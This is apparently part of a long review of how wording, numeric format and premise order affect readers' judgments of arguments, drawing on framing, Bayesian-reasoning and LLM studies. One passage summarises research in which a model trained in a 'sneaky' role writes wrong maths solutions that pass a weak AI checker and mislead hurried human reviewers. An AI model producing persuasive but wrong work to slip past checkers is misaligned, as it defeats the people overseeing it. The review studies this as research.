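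| Half full | 50% |
| Half empty | 20% |
| Three quarters full | 44% |
| A quarter empty | 21% |

The difference in the last pair fell just short of statistical significance, but the differences in all three pairs were in the same direction. Nobody asked the participants whether the glass was good or bad, so these results are hard to explain by the usual rival account of framing effects, in which a positive word such as "lean" or "survive" makes people think of good things.

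If the glass was equally likely to have started full or empty, the speakers' choices imply a 74% chance that a "half full" glass started empty (0.88 / (0.88 + 0.31)) and an 85% chance that a "half empty" one started full (0.69 / (0.69 + 0.12)). Listeners used the wording as a clue, but imperfectly. When they heard "half empty", 80% said the glass had been full, which is close to the implied figure, but when they heard "half full" they split evenly. Perhaps they assumed that a glass on a kitchen table usually starts out full.

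Sher and McKenzie repeated the cup experiment with real water. They gave people a full glass and an empty one and asked them, "just to get things started", to pour water from one to the other and put one cup on a marked square. They asked some people for a half-full cup and others for a half-empty one. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. The same happened when the requests used quarters and three quarters. Questionnaires showed that the participants had no idea what the experiment was about, so this inference doesn't seem to require deliberate thought.

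In another experiment, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up in three of the six rolls, 83% of those with one black side reported how often black had come up, but only 36% of those with five black sides did. Sher and McKenzie propose that speakers tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected. Speakers also tend to mention the larger part of a whole, which is the subject of *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*. If authors do the same, they would ordinarily write that the screening test "detects 90%", so "misses 10%" should catch a reader's attention.

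The research-team experiment is closer to the kind of judgment that an evaluator makes. In an earlier study by Duchon and colleagues, people playing the role of supervisors tended to give a larger budget to a team with 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one with 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50, which looks like a mistake because the two records are the same. Sher and McKenzie examined the speaker's side. Half of their participants read about a brilliant team with revolutionary successes and valiant failures, and half read about a hopeless team with the same success rate. Participants then described the team to a supervisor by completing three sentences, one of which required them to give either the number of successes or the number of failures. They were much more likely to give the number of successes when describing the brilliant team.

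A supervisor who hears of 30 successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. This evidence justifies the supervisors' decision to give more money, but it doesn't show that the increase was in proportion to what they had learned.

If people respond to wording because they infer from it how something compares with the norm, those who already know the norm should respond less. Fisher reports an experiment by Leong and colleagues that tested this prediction with basketball. Participants judged how valuable a high school player would be to a professional team after reading either that he made 60% of his free throws or that he missed 40%. The more they knew about basketball, the less the wording affected them. In a medical scenario, wording affected the same participants about equally regardless of their basketball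 knowledge, so those who knew basketball were not simply more careful readers. Wording still had some effect on knowledgeable participants in the basketball scenario, which suggests that comparison with a norm is only part of the explanation.

### Do listeners adjust when the signal is worthless?

A wording carries no information if the speaker had no choice about it, and little if the speaker wants to mislead. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) varied both conditions in six experiments with 1,211 participants, expecting each change to shrink the framing effect. Making speaker and listener competitors instead of collaborators reduced it consistently. Limiting the speaker's choice of wording reduced it only sometimes, mostly when the same participants saw both wordings.

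The result for competition supports the leakage account, since a liking for positive words should not depend on whose side the speaker is on. The other result is harder for that account to explain, because someone who understands that the speaker had to say "90% chance of winning" has no reason to treat the phrase as a recommendation. Either the participants didn't grasp that the speaker had no choice, or something besides inference also affects them. Telling evaluators that chance determined the wording may therefore not stop it from influencing them.

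In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at individual differences. They gave 597 American adults a news report about research finding that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do just as well as boys, and the other that boys do just as well as girls. The two are logically equivalent, but each makes the group mentioned second the standard. Participants then had to say which gender is naturally more skilled at maths.

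Among the 29% who did not cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, compared with 35% after reading that boys do as well as girls. The wording had a smaller effect on those who did cite the sentences, with 51% and 29% choosing boys.

Holmes and colleagues also measured how well each person could pick up such hints. They described a journalist who privately believes that one of two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, is better at running, although a study found them equal. Participants then had to say which sentence the journalist would write. Those who had chosen the group that their version of the maths report used as the standard gave the expected answer 80% of the time on average, against 70% for the rest. The difference is modest and only a correlation, but it remained when the researchers took into account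 other social and reasoning skills. It also appeared in a second experiment, which included groups with no reputation for maths, such as Montanans and Wyomingites. In that experiment, participants who cited the sentences showed a smaller effect only when there was a stereotype to reject, so it seems that some people notice a hint and refuse to accept it.

The maths report also shows that a reader can interpret a hint correctly and still be wrong to act on it. Leaked information deserves weight only if the speaker is likely to know something the listener doesn't. The report's wording reveals, at most, the journalist's assumption that boys set the standard. The report described test scores from about seven million students, and the journalist's assumption is very weak evidence against them. The supervisors in the research-team study had better reason to rely on the wording, because the person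 describing the team presumably knew things about it that they did not.

### The disputed case of the 600 lives

Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, the most famous framing effect, is much harder to explain as a sensible response to information. Several researchers have argued that its two versions never had the same content. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) review three of their arguments in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*.

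Anton Kühberger pointed out that the certain option, "200 people will be saved", is incomplete because it leaves out the other 400, while the risky option states both of its outcomes. When he added to the certain option that 400 people will not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that deleting part of the risky option, so that it is incomplete too, also changes the effect radically.

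Later experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) combined 18 descriptions of the options into 81 variants of the problem and gave them to two samples, of 906 and 521 people. The completeness of the descriptions mattered, but a considerable framing effect remained after they had balanced it out. DeKay then ran a replication with 1,697 people and found that the effect persisted among the 477 who chose between completely described options (*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*).

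David Mandel argues that people naturally take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. If they likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the certain option may turn out better than stated under the first wording and worse than stated under the second, so it would be sensible to like it more under the first. McKenzie and colleagues answer that the effect also occurs with gambles for money, where it isn't plausible to read a certain gain of a stated sum as a minimum.

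Bart Geurts used a substitution test, in which swapping two phrases that mean the same should leave the meaning of the whole sentence unchanged. But saying it is good that 200 people will be saved clearly doesn't mean the same as saying it is good that 400 will die, and the two statements even seem to contradict each other. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the phrases differ in meaning but doubt that this matters unless they also give the listener different information. That seems right for this problem, because a speaker who says "good" judges one part of the outcome at a time, whereas someone choosing between two programmes has to consider everyone who lives and everyone who dies.

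McKenzie and colleagues could have replaced these arguments with their own account, but they say that nobody has established it for risky choices. To justify the participants' responses, the account would have to show that some background fact leads speakers to use the wording and that the same fact makes the listeners' choice a good one. The original problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved, or both in terms of deaths, so it is not obvious why a speaker who talks about saving lives throughout would be recommending the certain option in particular.

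Sher and McKenzie have some preliminary evidence that speakers reveal their preferences in how they describe the programmes. They gave participants a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then asked them to describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants were free to word each option separately, and whatever their preference, they tended to describe the gamble as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600 will die. The results therefore show little about what a listener should infer when a speaker describes both options in the same terms.

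McKenzie and colleagues defend the choices people make in the disease problem on different grounds. A person may have no settled preference between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving everyone, in which case neither choice is a mistake, even if the wording decides it. Many participants in their experiments also thought it reasonable to respond differently to the two versions. This defence may excuse the participants, but it gives a tester no reason to think that they learned anything from the wording. So some well-known framing effects are probably sensible inferences, but a tester can't assume that all of them are.

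### Why an odd paraphrase is also a signal

Readers also draw conclusions from unusual wording, so a tester who chooses wording meant to favour neither side may still influence them. This could happen if the tester replaced "detects 90% of people with the disease" with a sentence giving both figures, or with a more technical one.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which includes being brief, orderly and clear. He called these requirements maxims of manner. When a speaker seems to break one, the listener looks for a reason and may infer something the speaker conveyed without stating it, which Grice called an implicature. In his example, a critic writes that a singer produced a series of sounds closely matching the score of a song, instead of writing that she sang it. Readers conclude that the performance was bad,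 although the critic doesn't say so.

Less extreme cases work the same way. "Bill stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake. "Bill caused the car to stop" suggests that he did something else, perhaps pulling out a cable, because otherwise the speaker would have used the easier, ordinary phrase. Some recent models of conversation treat this as another Bayesian inference. The listener assumes that the speaker weighs how informative a phrase is against the effort of producing it, and so infers that there was a reason for any extra effort.

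Suppose a rewriter changes "detects 90% of people with it" to "returns a positive result in 90% of individuals in whom the disease is in fact present". The figure is the same, but a reader may wonder why the author wrote "in fact" and suspect some doubt about who really has the disease. Giving both figures, as in "detects 90% and misses 10%", avoids choosing between the two descriptions and is probably the best option for this sentence. It still draws attention to the misses, and some readers will ask why the author added the second figure when the first already implied it.

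McKenzie and colleagues mention the choice between active and passive sentences, and between "6" and "half a dozen", as further cases of information leakage. Frege counted the active and passive versions of his sentence about Plataea as having the same conceptual content, but a reader could still learn something from an author's preference for one of them. A reader can infer something from any wording, but most of what leaks in this way has no bearing on whether an argument is sound, so a tester can safely ignore it.

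### When a machine chooses the words

An author who chooses between "detects" and "misses" may be responding to what they know about the test. A program that paraphrases the author's text usually has only the text to go on, so its choice can't depend on facts the author knew but left out. An evaluator who knows that a program chose the words should treat the choice as uninformative, and so loses any information the author's choice carried. If the evaluator doesn't know, they will attribute the program's choice to the author and draw a false conclusion.

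Suppose the author in the invented example knows that the test is poor and writes that it misses 10% of cases. A committee member who reads this puts the chance that the test is poor at 75% and recommends waiting for a better one. The tester's program changes the phrase to "detects 90% of cases". Another member, who reads the new version, puts the chance at 33% and sees less point in waiting. Both members reasoned correctly from what they read, but the tester sees different verdicts on logically equivalent arguments and raises a false alarm about an honest author.

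Dishonest authors can exploit the same habit. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had to persuade someone to choose one of the programmes in the disease problem. Those arguing for the certain option were more likely to describe the outcomes as lives saved, a description that makes people choose it. They needed no special training to do this and didn't have to say anything false.

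Listeners can guard against misleading wording if they know what the speaker wants. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a guessing game in which one sent descriptions and the other drew conclusions from them. In the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guess was right. The descriptions in these rounds were informative. In the next 16, the sender scored only when the guess was wrong. Senders stopped choosing their wording consistently, and guessers stopped drawing inferences from it. These guessers knew the scoring rules and received feedback, whereas an evaluator often doesn't know whether an author is trying to help or to deceive.

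Such uncertainty doesn't make all wording equally worthless. Suppose half of the authors in the screening example want to sell the test and always write "detects 90%", while the other half keep the habits assumed earlier. The probability of reading "misses 10%" is then 0.3 if the test is poor and 0.1 if it isn't, and the probability of reading "detects 90%" is 0.7 or 0.9. With the same starting point of 50%, this gives:

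- P(poor | "misses") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%
- P(poor | "detects") = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 44%

The flattering description now lowers the reader's estimate by about 6 points instead of 17. The unflattering one is as informative as before, because nobody who wants to sell the test would use it.

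## How clearer wording changes what a reader can work out

A reader who notices that an author wrote "misses" instead of "detects" may learn something that the text leaves out. Rewording can also help a reader draw conclusions from what the text already contains. For example, a doctor who has every figure needed may fail to reach the right conclusion, then reach it at once when someone lays out the same figures differently, without hinting at the answer.

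### The same information, but different work

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who was also one of the founders of AI research, described this difference precisely in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). He defined two relations between ways of writing down or storing information:

- Two versions are mutually reconstructible if someone could build each from the other without loss. Simon's own term was "informational equivalence", but this is a different condition from Sher and McKenzie's information equivalence, which concerns what a listener infers from a speaker's choice.
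- Two versions are computationally equivalent if a reader can draw the same inferences from both with about the same amount of work.

Simon thought no language for describing representations could be entirely neutral, because any language is itself a representation. Comparing two versions directly avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to restate their shared content in a third form.

His example is a rectangle ABCD in which AB is twice as long as BC. E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of CD. One line joins E to F and another joins A to C. Do they cross inside the rectangle? A reader could receive this problem in three forms:

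1. As sentences, together with the axioms of plane geometry. The reader has to prove a theorem.
2. As coordinates. If D is at (0, 0), A at (0, 1) and C at (2, 0), then EF is the line *x* = 1 and AC is the line *y* = 1 − *x*/2. Solving the two equations gives the point (1, ½), which is inside the rectangle.
3. As a drawing. The reader looks and sees the crossing.

Simon thought that each of the three forms could be reconstructed from the others, but that they were "not at all computationally equivalent", since most people would find the first hardest and the third easiest. He also expected most people who heard the problem in words to picture the rectangle immediately. Readers can therefore make up for an unhelpful version by translating it into an easier one, if they know how.

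Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, divided the reader's work into three parts: searching for the relevant information, recognising that it fits a rule, and applying the rule to infer something new. They illustrated the work of searching with a physics problem about two weights hanging from ropes and three pulleys, which takes seven inferences to solve whether it is presented in sentences or as a diagram. With sentences, a solver must keep going back through the list to find which rope passes over which pulley, and their model examined 138 items in the process. In the diagram, the next item needed is always beside the current one, so the solver hardly has to search. The count of 138 depends on a simple assumed rule for moving through the list and isn't a measurement of human effort, but the example shows how two versions of a problem can require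 the same logical steps and very different amounts of work.

The philosopher David Waszek objects that this kind of comparison never ranks two representations independently of the task. In *Informational equivalence but computational differences* (2023), he imagines a university that keeps its student files on paper. If the archivists shelve the files by student number, they can quickly find the file of anyone who remembers their number. Shelving by name helps students who have forgotten their numbers, but makes adding a new file more work. Similarly, rewording an argument may make one question about it easier to answer and another harder.

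### The screening argument in counts

Here is the screening argument with its percentages turned into numbers of people:

> Of 1,000 people, 10 have a certain disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 people without it, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the about 98 people who test positive have the disease, and treatment should wait for a second test.

A reader can derive either version from the other, apart from a small error because this version rounds 89.1 healthy people to 89. But a reader of the original has to work out that 99% of people are healthy, multiply twice and compare the results, whereas a reader of this version only has to see that 89 is more than 9.

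Psychologists call such numbers natural frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the research on them in a 2017 meta-analysis. It found that on average 4% of participants solved problems of this kind when the figures were probabilities and 24% when they were counts, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). An earlier stage of the project, presented in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covered 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Counts helped less when both versions came with a picture, presumably because the picture already gave some of the same help. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015), the shares of correct answers were higher than the meta-analysis averages, at 19.7% with percentages and 38.8%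 with counts.

Even when a problem gives counts, most people don't reach the right answer, and the wording around the numbers also matters. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, rewording medical problems from earlier research without changing the counts. In the standard wording of one problem, "12 of every 15 such women" test positive. The new wording spelled out which 15 women these were and introduced the false positives with the phrase "In addition to those 12 women". The share of exactly correct answers in three of the experiments was as follows:

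| Experiment | Percentages | Counts, standard wording | Counts, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| 4 | not tested | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

In the first experiment, counts had no advantage over percentages until the wording improved. Some earlier studies may therefore have attributed to counts an effect that came partly from the wording. In the fifth experiment, 86.7% of participants solved an arithmetic problem, but at most 21.1% of any group solved the medical one. Most participants could evidently do arithmetic but didn't see which calculation the medical problem needed.

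The phrase "in addition to" is a hint that the reader should add two numbers. That might be unfair help in an exam, but it seems harmless in an argument. It adds no evidence about who is ill and only helps the reader work out what the evidence implies.

### Why counts help

Researchers disagree about why counts are easier. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews the two main explanations. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed the first, which is that people are good at handling numbers as running tallies of cases because that is how they encounter events. A calculator built for Arabic numerals would fail if someone entered Roman ones, and they think percentages cause people similar trouble. The second explanation is that counts make it obvious which groups are inside which. The 9 ill people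 who test positive are among the 10 who are ill, who are among the 1,000. On this view, any other format that shows the groups equally well should help as much.

Sirota and colleagues also tested counts that each start from a fresh total, so the groups no longer fit inside one another. Even with improved wording, only 4.3% of participants answered correctly, compared with 22.7% for ordinary counts. Expressing a percentage as a number of people is therefore not enough. But this result doesn't settle the dispute. Running tallies also keep the groups inside one another, so both explanations predict it.

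Fenwick and colleagues think skill matters more than either explanation implies. With training, people can learn to solve these problems in either format, and a small minority solve the percentage version without help. The researchers suggest that counts make one method easy for beginners to find, while experts have several methods to choose from.

A rewriter can give readers an easier way to solve a problem, but some won't use it. Weber and colleagues found that many participants who received counts turned them back into probabilities and then attempted the harder calculation. The researchers attribute this to schooling in Germany, where students mostly learn to calculate with probabilities.

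### Information that a limited reader can use

It may seem odd that the counts version can tell a reader more than the percentages from which someone calculated it. In the standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon founded, it can't. Let *X* be a text and *Y* the answer to some question. The entropy H(*Y*) measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads the text, and H(*Y* | *X*) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the text carries about the answer is the difference:

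I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

A result called the data processing inequality states that no calculation *t* on the text can increase this quantity:

I(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

But Shannon's theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, they contain a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plain text, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Decrypting them makes them readable without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

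To capture this, Xu and colleagues limit the reader to a set V of rules for turning a text into a prediction. Each rule assigns probabilities to the possible answers. If a rule gives the true answer a probability of *q*, its penalty is −log₂ *q*, which is zero for a confident right answer and grows as *q* falls. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(*Y* | *X*), is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve. H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average penalty without the text. The usable information is again the difference:

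I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

V must include rules that let the reader ignore the text, so usable information can't be negative. If V contains every possible rule, the definition gives the same result as Shannon's.

In a hypothetical case, a reader sees arguments about two tests equally often: the screening test and a cruder test for people who already have symptoms.

| | Screening test | Test for people with symptoms |
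|---|---|---|
| People who have the disease | 1% | 40% |
| Ill people who test positive | 90% | 90% |
| Healthy people who test positive | 9% | 45% |
| Ill people who test positive, per 1,000 tested | 9 | 360 |
| Healthy people who test positive, per 1,000 tested | about 89 | 270 |

The question is whether most people who test positive are healthy. The answer is yes for the first test and no for the second, so the reader has one bit of uncertainty before reading anything. Suppose this reader can tell which of two numbers in a text is larger but can't multiply.

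If the text gives the three percentages, comparing them doesn't help the reader work out the answer. In both cases the share of people who have the disease is the smallest number and the detection rate is the largest, so every comparison gives the same result. The reader can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½, for a penalty of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

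If the text gives the two counts, the reader compares 9 with 89 or 360 with 270 and is right every time, so the penalty is zero and the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Both texts contain one bit in Shannon's sense, because both show which test the argument is about. A reader who can multiply could use the whole bit in either text.

Whether writing out the two products adds a reason to the screening argument therefore depends on the reader. It adds none for a reader who can already calculate them, but it lets the reader in the example know the answer instead of guessing, even though the facts about the disease and the test haven't changed. So a rewording isn't neutral just because each version can be reconstructed from the other. The two versions also have to be computationally equivalent for the particular evaluator, or the new one may give that evaluator a good reason to change their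 verdict. Sentence order can matter in the same way to a reader who can keep only a few sentences in mind.

Usable information is easier to estimate for AI models than for human readers, because nobody can list the rules a human reader is able to follow. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, estimated it for product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They asked an AI model whether it would select each product, then trained a second model to predict these decisions with and without the listing's text. Listings created after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision than older ones. For human readers, the estimate was a drop of 0.015 bits, which could easily be chance. When an AI model reworded the old listings without changing the facts, the gain was only 0.019 bits, so polishing a text doesn't necessarily make it more usable,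 even for a machine.

These figures measure how predictable a decision is, not how good it is. A word like "junk" can raise the score by making it obvious that the model will reject the product. The human estimate is also weaker than the machine one, because it relies on people's guesses about how well someone else could predict their choices.

### Clearer for whom?

In the example, whether the counts were clearer depended entirely on the reader's abilities. Real readers' abilities matter too, but studies differ on who gains most. Chapman and Liu tested 342 college students for *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009) and found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. According to the editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015), Rocio Garcia-Retamero and colleagues found that showing the counts as a grid helped patients who were poor with numbers more than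 it helped others. The two results are compatible if a reader needs some skill to use written counts and the grid replaces part of that skill.

How much help a text should give also depends on what its reader already knows. In 1996 Danielle McNamara and colleagues gave junior high school students four versions of a biology text, which differed in how clearly they connected neighbouring sentences and how clearly they related each part to the main theme. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the well-connected text. Those who knew more did better with the least connected version, but only on tasks that required inference or problem solving. The researchers concluded that gaps in the text had made the knowledgeable students think. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) quotes them as saying that overly explicit writing "prevents the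 audience from actively processing what we have to say".

This is not a pure test of wording, because making a text more connected usually means adding definitions and background facts. The students were also trying to learn from the text, whereas an evaluator has to decide whether it is right. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the most explicit version of an argument is the best one for every evaluator. A specialist who reads a version with every step spelled out may check it less carefully than one who has to fill in the steps.

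Even for the same reader, the clearest version can depend on the question. The screening argument recommends a second test, so a doctor may want to know how likely illness would be after a second positive result. This is easy to work out with odds, which start at 1 to 99 that a person is ill. Each positive result multiplies the odds by ten, because ill people test positive ten times as often as healthy people (90% against 9%). The odds are therefore 10 to 99 after one positive result and, if the two tests make their mistakes independently, 100 to 99 after two, which is about an even chance. With the counts, the doctor would first have to work out 90% of 9 and 9% of 89.

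In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) compared the two formats in a study of 329 medical and psychology students. Each student worked with both formats, using slightly different figures from those in the screening argument.

| Question | Correct with counts | Correct with odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
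| Chance of infection after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

The two versions did not contain exactly the same information. The odds version gave rounded figures (a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by eight, and a negative result divides them by five), so a reader could work out the test's error rates only approximately. But neither question required the exact rates, so the reversal mostly reflects how much work each format required. With either format, almost no one could answer the second question.

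### When a text only feels clearer

Schulz and colleagues also asked the students how easy the information was to understand, on a scale from −50 to 50. The median rating was 19 for counts and −15 for odds, even though students answered the harder question, about two tests, correctly more often with odds. They gave only one rating for each format, so they may have had the easier question in mind. A researcher who used only the ratings would have missed the advantage of odds on the harder question.

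A text can also gain credibility from features that don't help readers answer any question. In a 2000 study by Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh, participants rated how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. They rated "woes unite foes" as more accurate than "woes unite enemies", although the rhyme is no evidence about how enemies behave in a crisis. The advantage shrank when the researchers told participants to separate the claim from its poetic qualities. One common explanation is that people find rhymes easier to process and mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

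Later research extended the finding to advertising, with less uniform results. In 2013 Petra Filkuková and Sven Hroar Klempe found that people judged rhyming commercial slogans more trustworthy than non-rhyming ones. For public-interest messages, separate groups rated both kinds favourably, and people preferred the rhymes only when they compared the two directly. The effect of rhyme seems to depend on the material and on whether readers can see the alternative.

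Rhyme and counts both make a text easier to process, but counts also let the reader work out things like the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. A reader can't work out anything about enemies from "woes unite foes" that they couldn't work out from the same claim without the rhyme.

The difference is harder to see when an AI model writes the text and its developers reward it for being convincing. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions to school maths problems that were easy to check. A smaller model learned to judge whether solutions were correct. The larger model learned to write solutions that the smaller one would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

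The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Training to write for a weak AI checker therefore made correct solutions clearer to people, but it also produced errors that were harder for them to notice. An evaluator could not tell whether a solution was helpful or sneaky just from how easy it was to accept.

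### Telling understanding from confidence

Confidence is a poor sign of understanding in problems like the screening argument. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) notes that people misjudge what a positive test means while feeling very certain. It attributes most of these errors to misunderstanding the problem rather than to faulty arithmetic. A rewording that made readers more confident without correcting that misunderstanding would make matters worse.

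A right verdict doesn't prove that a reader followed the argument either. In the first experiment by Sirota and colleagues, the correct answer was about 1.9%. Among readers who saw the counts in their standard wording, 84 gave answers between 1% and 2%, but 70 of those had ignored the test and repeated the share of people who have the disease. The 19% of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists who put the chance of cancer at 1% may have done the same. If so, they would have agreed with the screening argument that most people who test positive are healthy without having followed it.

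It is more informative to give evaluators flawed arguments as well as sound ones. A tester could change the screening argument so that the disease affects one person in five and leave its conclusion as it was. Of 1,000 people, 180 ill people and 72 healthy people would then test positive, so it would be false that most people who test positive are healthy. Someone who understands the argument should accept the original and reject this version. Suppose that a tester tries two rewordings on both, with these invented results:

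| Wording | Accept the sound argument | Accept the flawed argument | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| First rewording | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Second rewording | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Both rewordings raise acceptance of the sound argument by 20 points. The first also helps evaluators notice the flaw, while the second makes them more willing to accept any argument. A tester who used only the sound argument could not tell the rewordings apart. The second rewording's effect is similar to what happened with Zhou's AI judge, which came to approve more answers even though the share of correct answers barely changed.

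Further questions can show what evaluators have understood. McNamara's students needed different knowledge to recall a sentence than to solve a new problem, and the benefit of the less connected text appeared only when they solved new problems. After presenting the screening argument, a tester could ask how many people would test positive if the disease were twice as common. The answer is about 106 in 1,000 (18 ill people and 88 healthy ones), which the reader can't copy from either version. Such questions can also serve as a control in the rewording test. If the tester also records confidence, it should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones.

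All of these measurements require some arguments or questions with known answers. When testers don't know whether an argument is sound, they have to construct similar ones whose soundness they do know and assume that the rewording affects evaluators in the same way. This is reasonable for two arguments about screening tests, but less so when the original argument is too difficult for the tester to build a flawed copy.

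## How order and emphasis change understanding

An author chooses the order and emphasis of an argument as well as its words and numbers. Changing the order seems like the safest alteration a rewriter could make. "A and B" is true in the same circumstances as "B and A", so the same premises support the same conclusions in any order. The same holds for evidence. According to Sarnoff's *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (2025), research on how people revise their beliefs over time has concentrated on one implication of Bayes' rule, that the order of the evidence should make no difference.

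But a reader doesn't receive a set of premises. A reader receives sentences one at a time, and each sentence depends on its neighbours. Swapping the first two sentences of the screening argument shows how:

> A test detects 90% of people with a certain disease and wrongly flags 9% of people without it. One person in 100 has the disease.

The word "it" now comes before anything it could refer to. To fix this, a rewriter has to put "a certain disease" in the first sentence and "the disease" in the second, so even the simplest reordering involves some rewording.

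The word "and" can also suggest more than its logical meaning. "She took the tablets and felt ill" suggests that the tablets made her ill, while "she felt ill and took the tablets" suggests that she took them because she was ill. Grice's maxim of being orderly explains the difference, because listeners expect to hear about events in the order they happened. Similarly, when the screening argument concludes that most people who test positive are healthy, "and treatment should wait for a second test", readers take the recommendation to follow from the claim before it. Swapping the two halves makes the reason look like an afterthought.

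A reader has to remember each premise until the step that uses it, or go back and look for it. The further apart the premise and the step are, the more work this takes.

### The screening argument in two other orders

Here is the argument with its conclusion first:

> Treatment should wait for a second test, because most people who test positive for a certain disease are healthy. One person in 100 has the disease. The first test detects 90% of people with it and wrongly flags 9% of people without it.

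Readers of this version know from the start what the figures are for, so they can look for the ones that show how many people with a positive result are healthy. But they find it harder to keep an open mind. A doctor who believes that a positive result means an 80% chance of illness will think the first sentence is wrong, and may then take "detects 90%" as confirmation.

There is some evidence that stating a claim before its support helps readers understand it. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990), in *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs, or 'Consider a Particle p....'*, ran three experiments with 70 undergraduates and found that texts were harder to understand when the proof came before the principle it proved. But an evaluator's job is to decide whether to reject a claim, which students reading about an established principle seldom have to do.

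The next version leaves until last the share of people who have the disease, known as the base rate:

> A test detects 90% of people with a certain disease and wrongly flags 9% of people without it. So most people who test positive are healthy, and treatment should wait for a second test. One person in 100 has the disease.

When readers reach the word "so", they have seen only the 90% and 9% figures, which make a positive result look trustworthy. The conclusion holds only if fewer than one person in 11 has the disease, and nothing so far indicates that. A hasty reader may reject the argument here and treat the last sentence as background, while a careful one may ask what is missing and realise how much the conclusion depends on the disease being rare, which is easier to overlook in the original.

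All three versions imply the same 9% chance of illness, and a reader could reconstruct any one from any other. These descriptions of what each version makes easy or hard are only predictions, based on what a reader has to do at each step.

### Shuffled premises and language models

Experimenters can test such predictions on AI models by shuffling premises thousands of times. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, wrote logic puzzles with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked models to prove a conclusion from a list of rules and facts. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. With 12 rules, all of them needed, the models succeeded this often:

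| Model | Rules in the order of the proof | Rules in an unrelated order | Rules in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Invented facts were usually the most common error. The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes made up a fact to make it apply.

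The researchers also reordered school maths problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The fact that he "lost 10 bills while getting home" comes last. One model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. The right answer is 240, because Thomas had 40 bills when he got home, spent 20 of them and tripled the remaining $400. All four models had solved the problem in its original order but failed this version. People might well make the same mistake.

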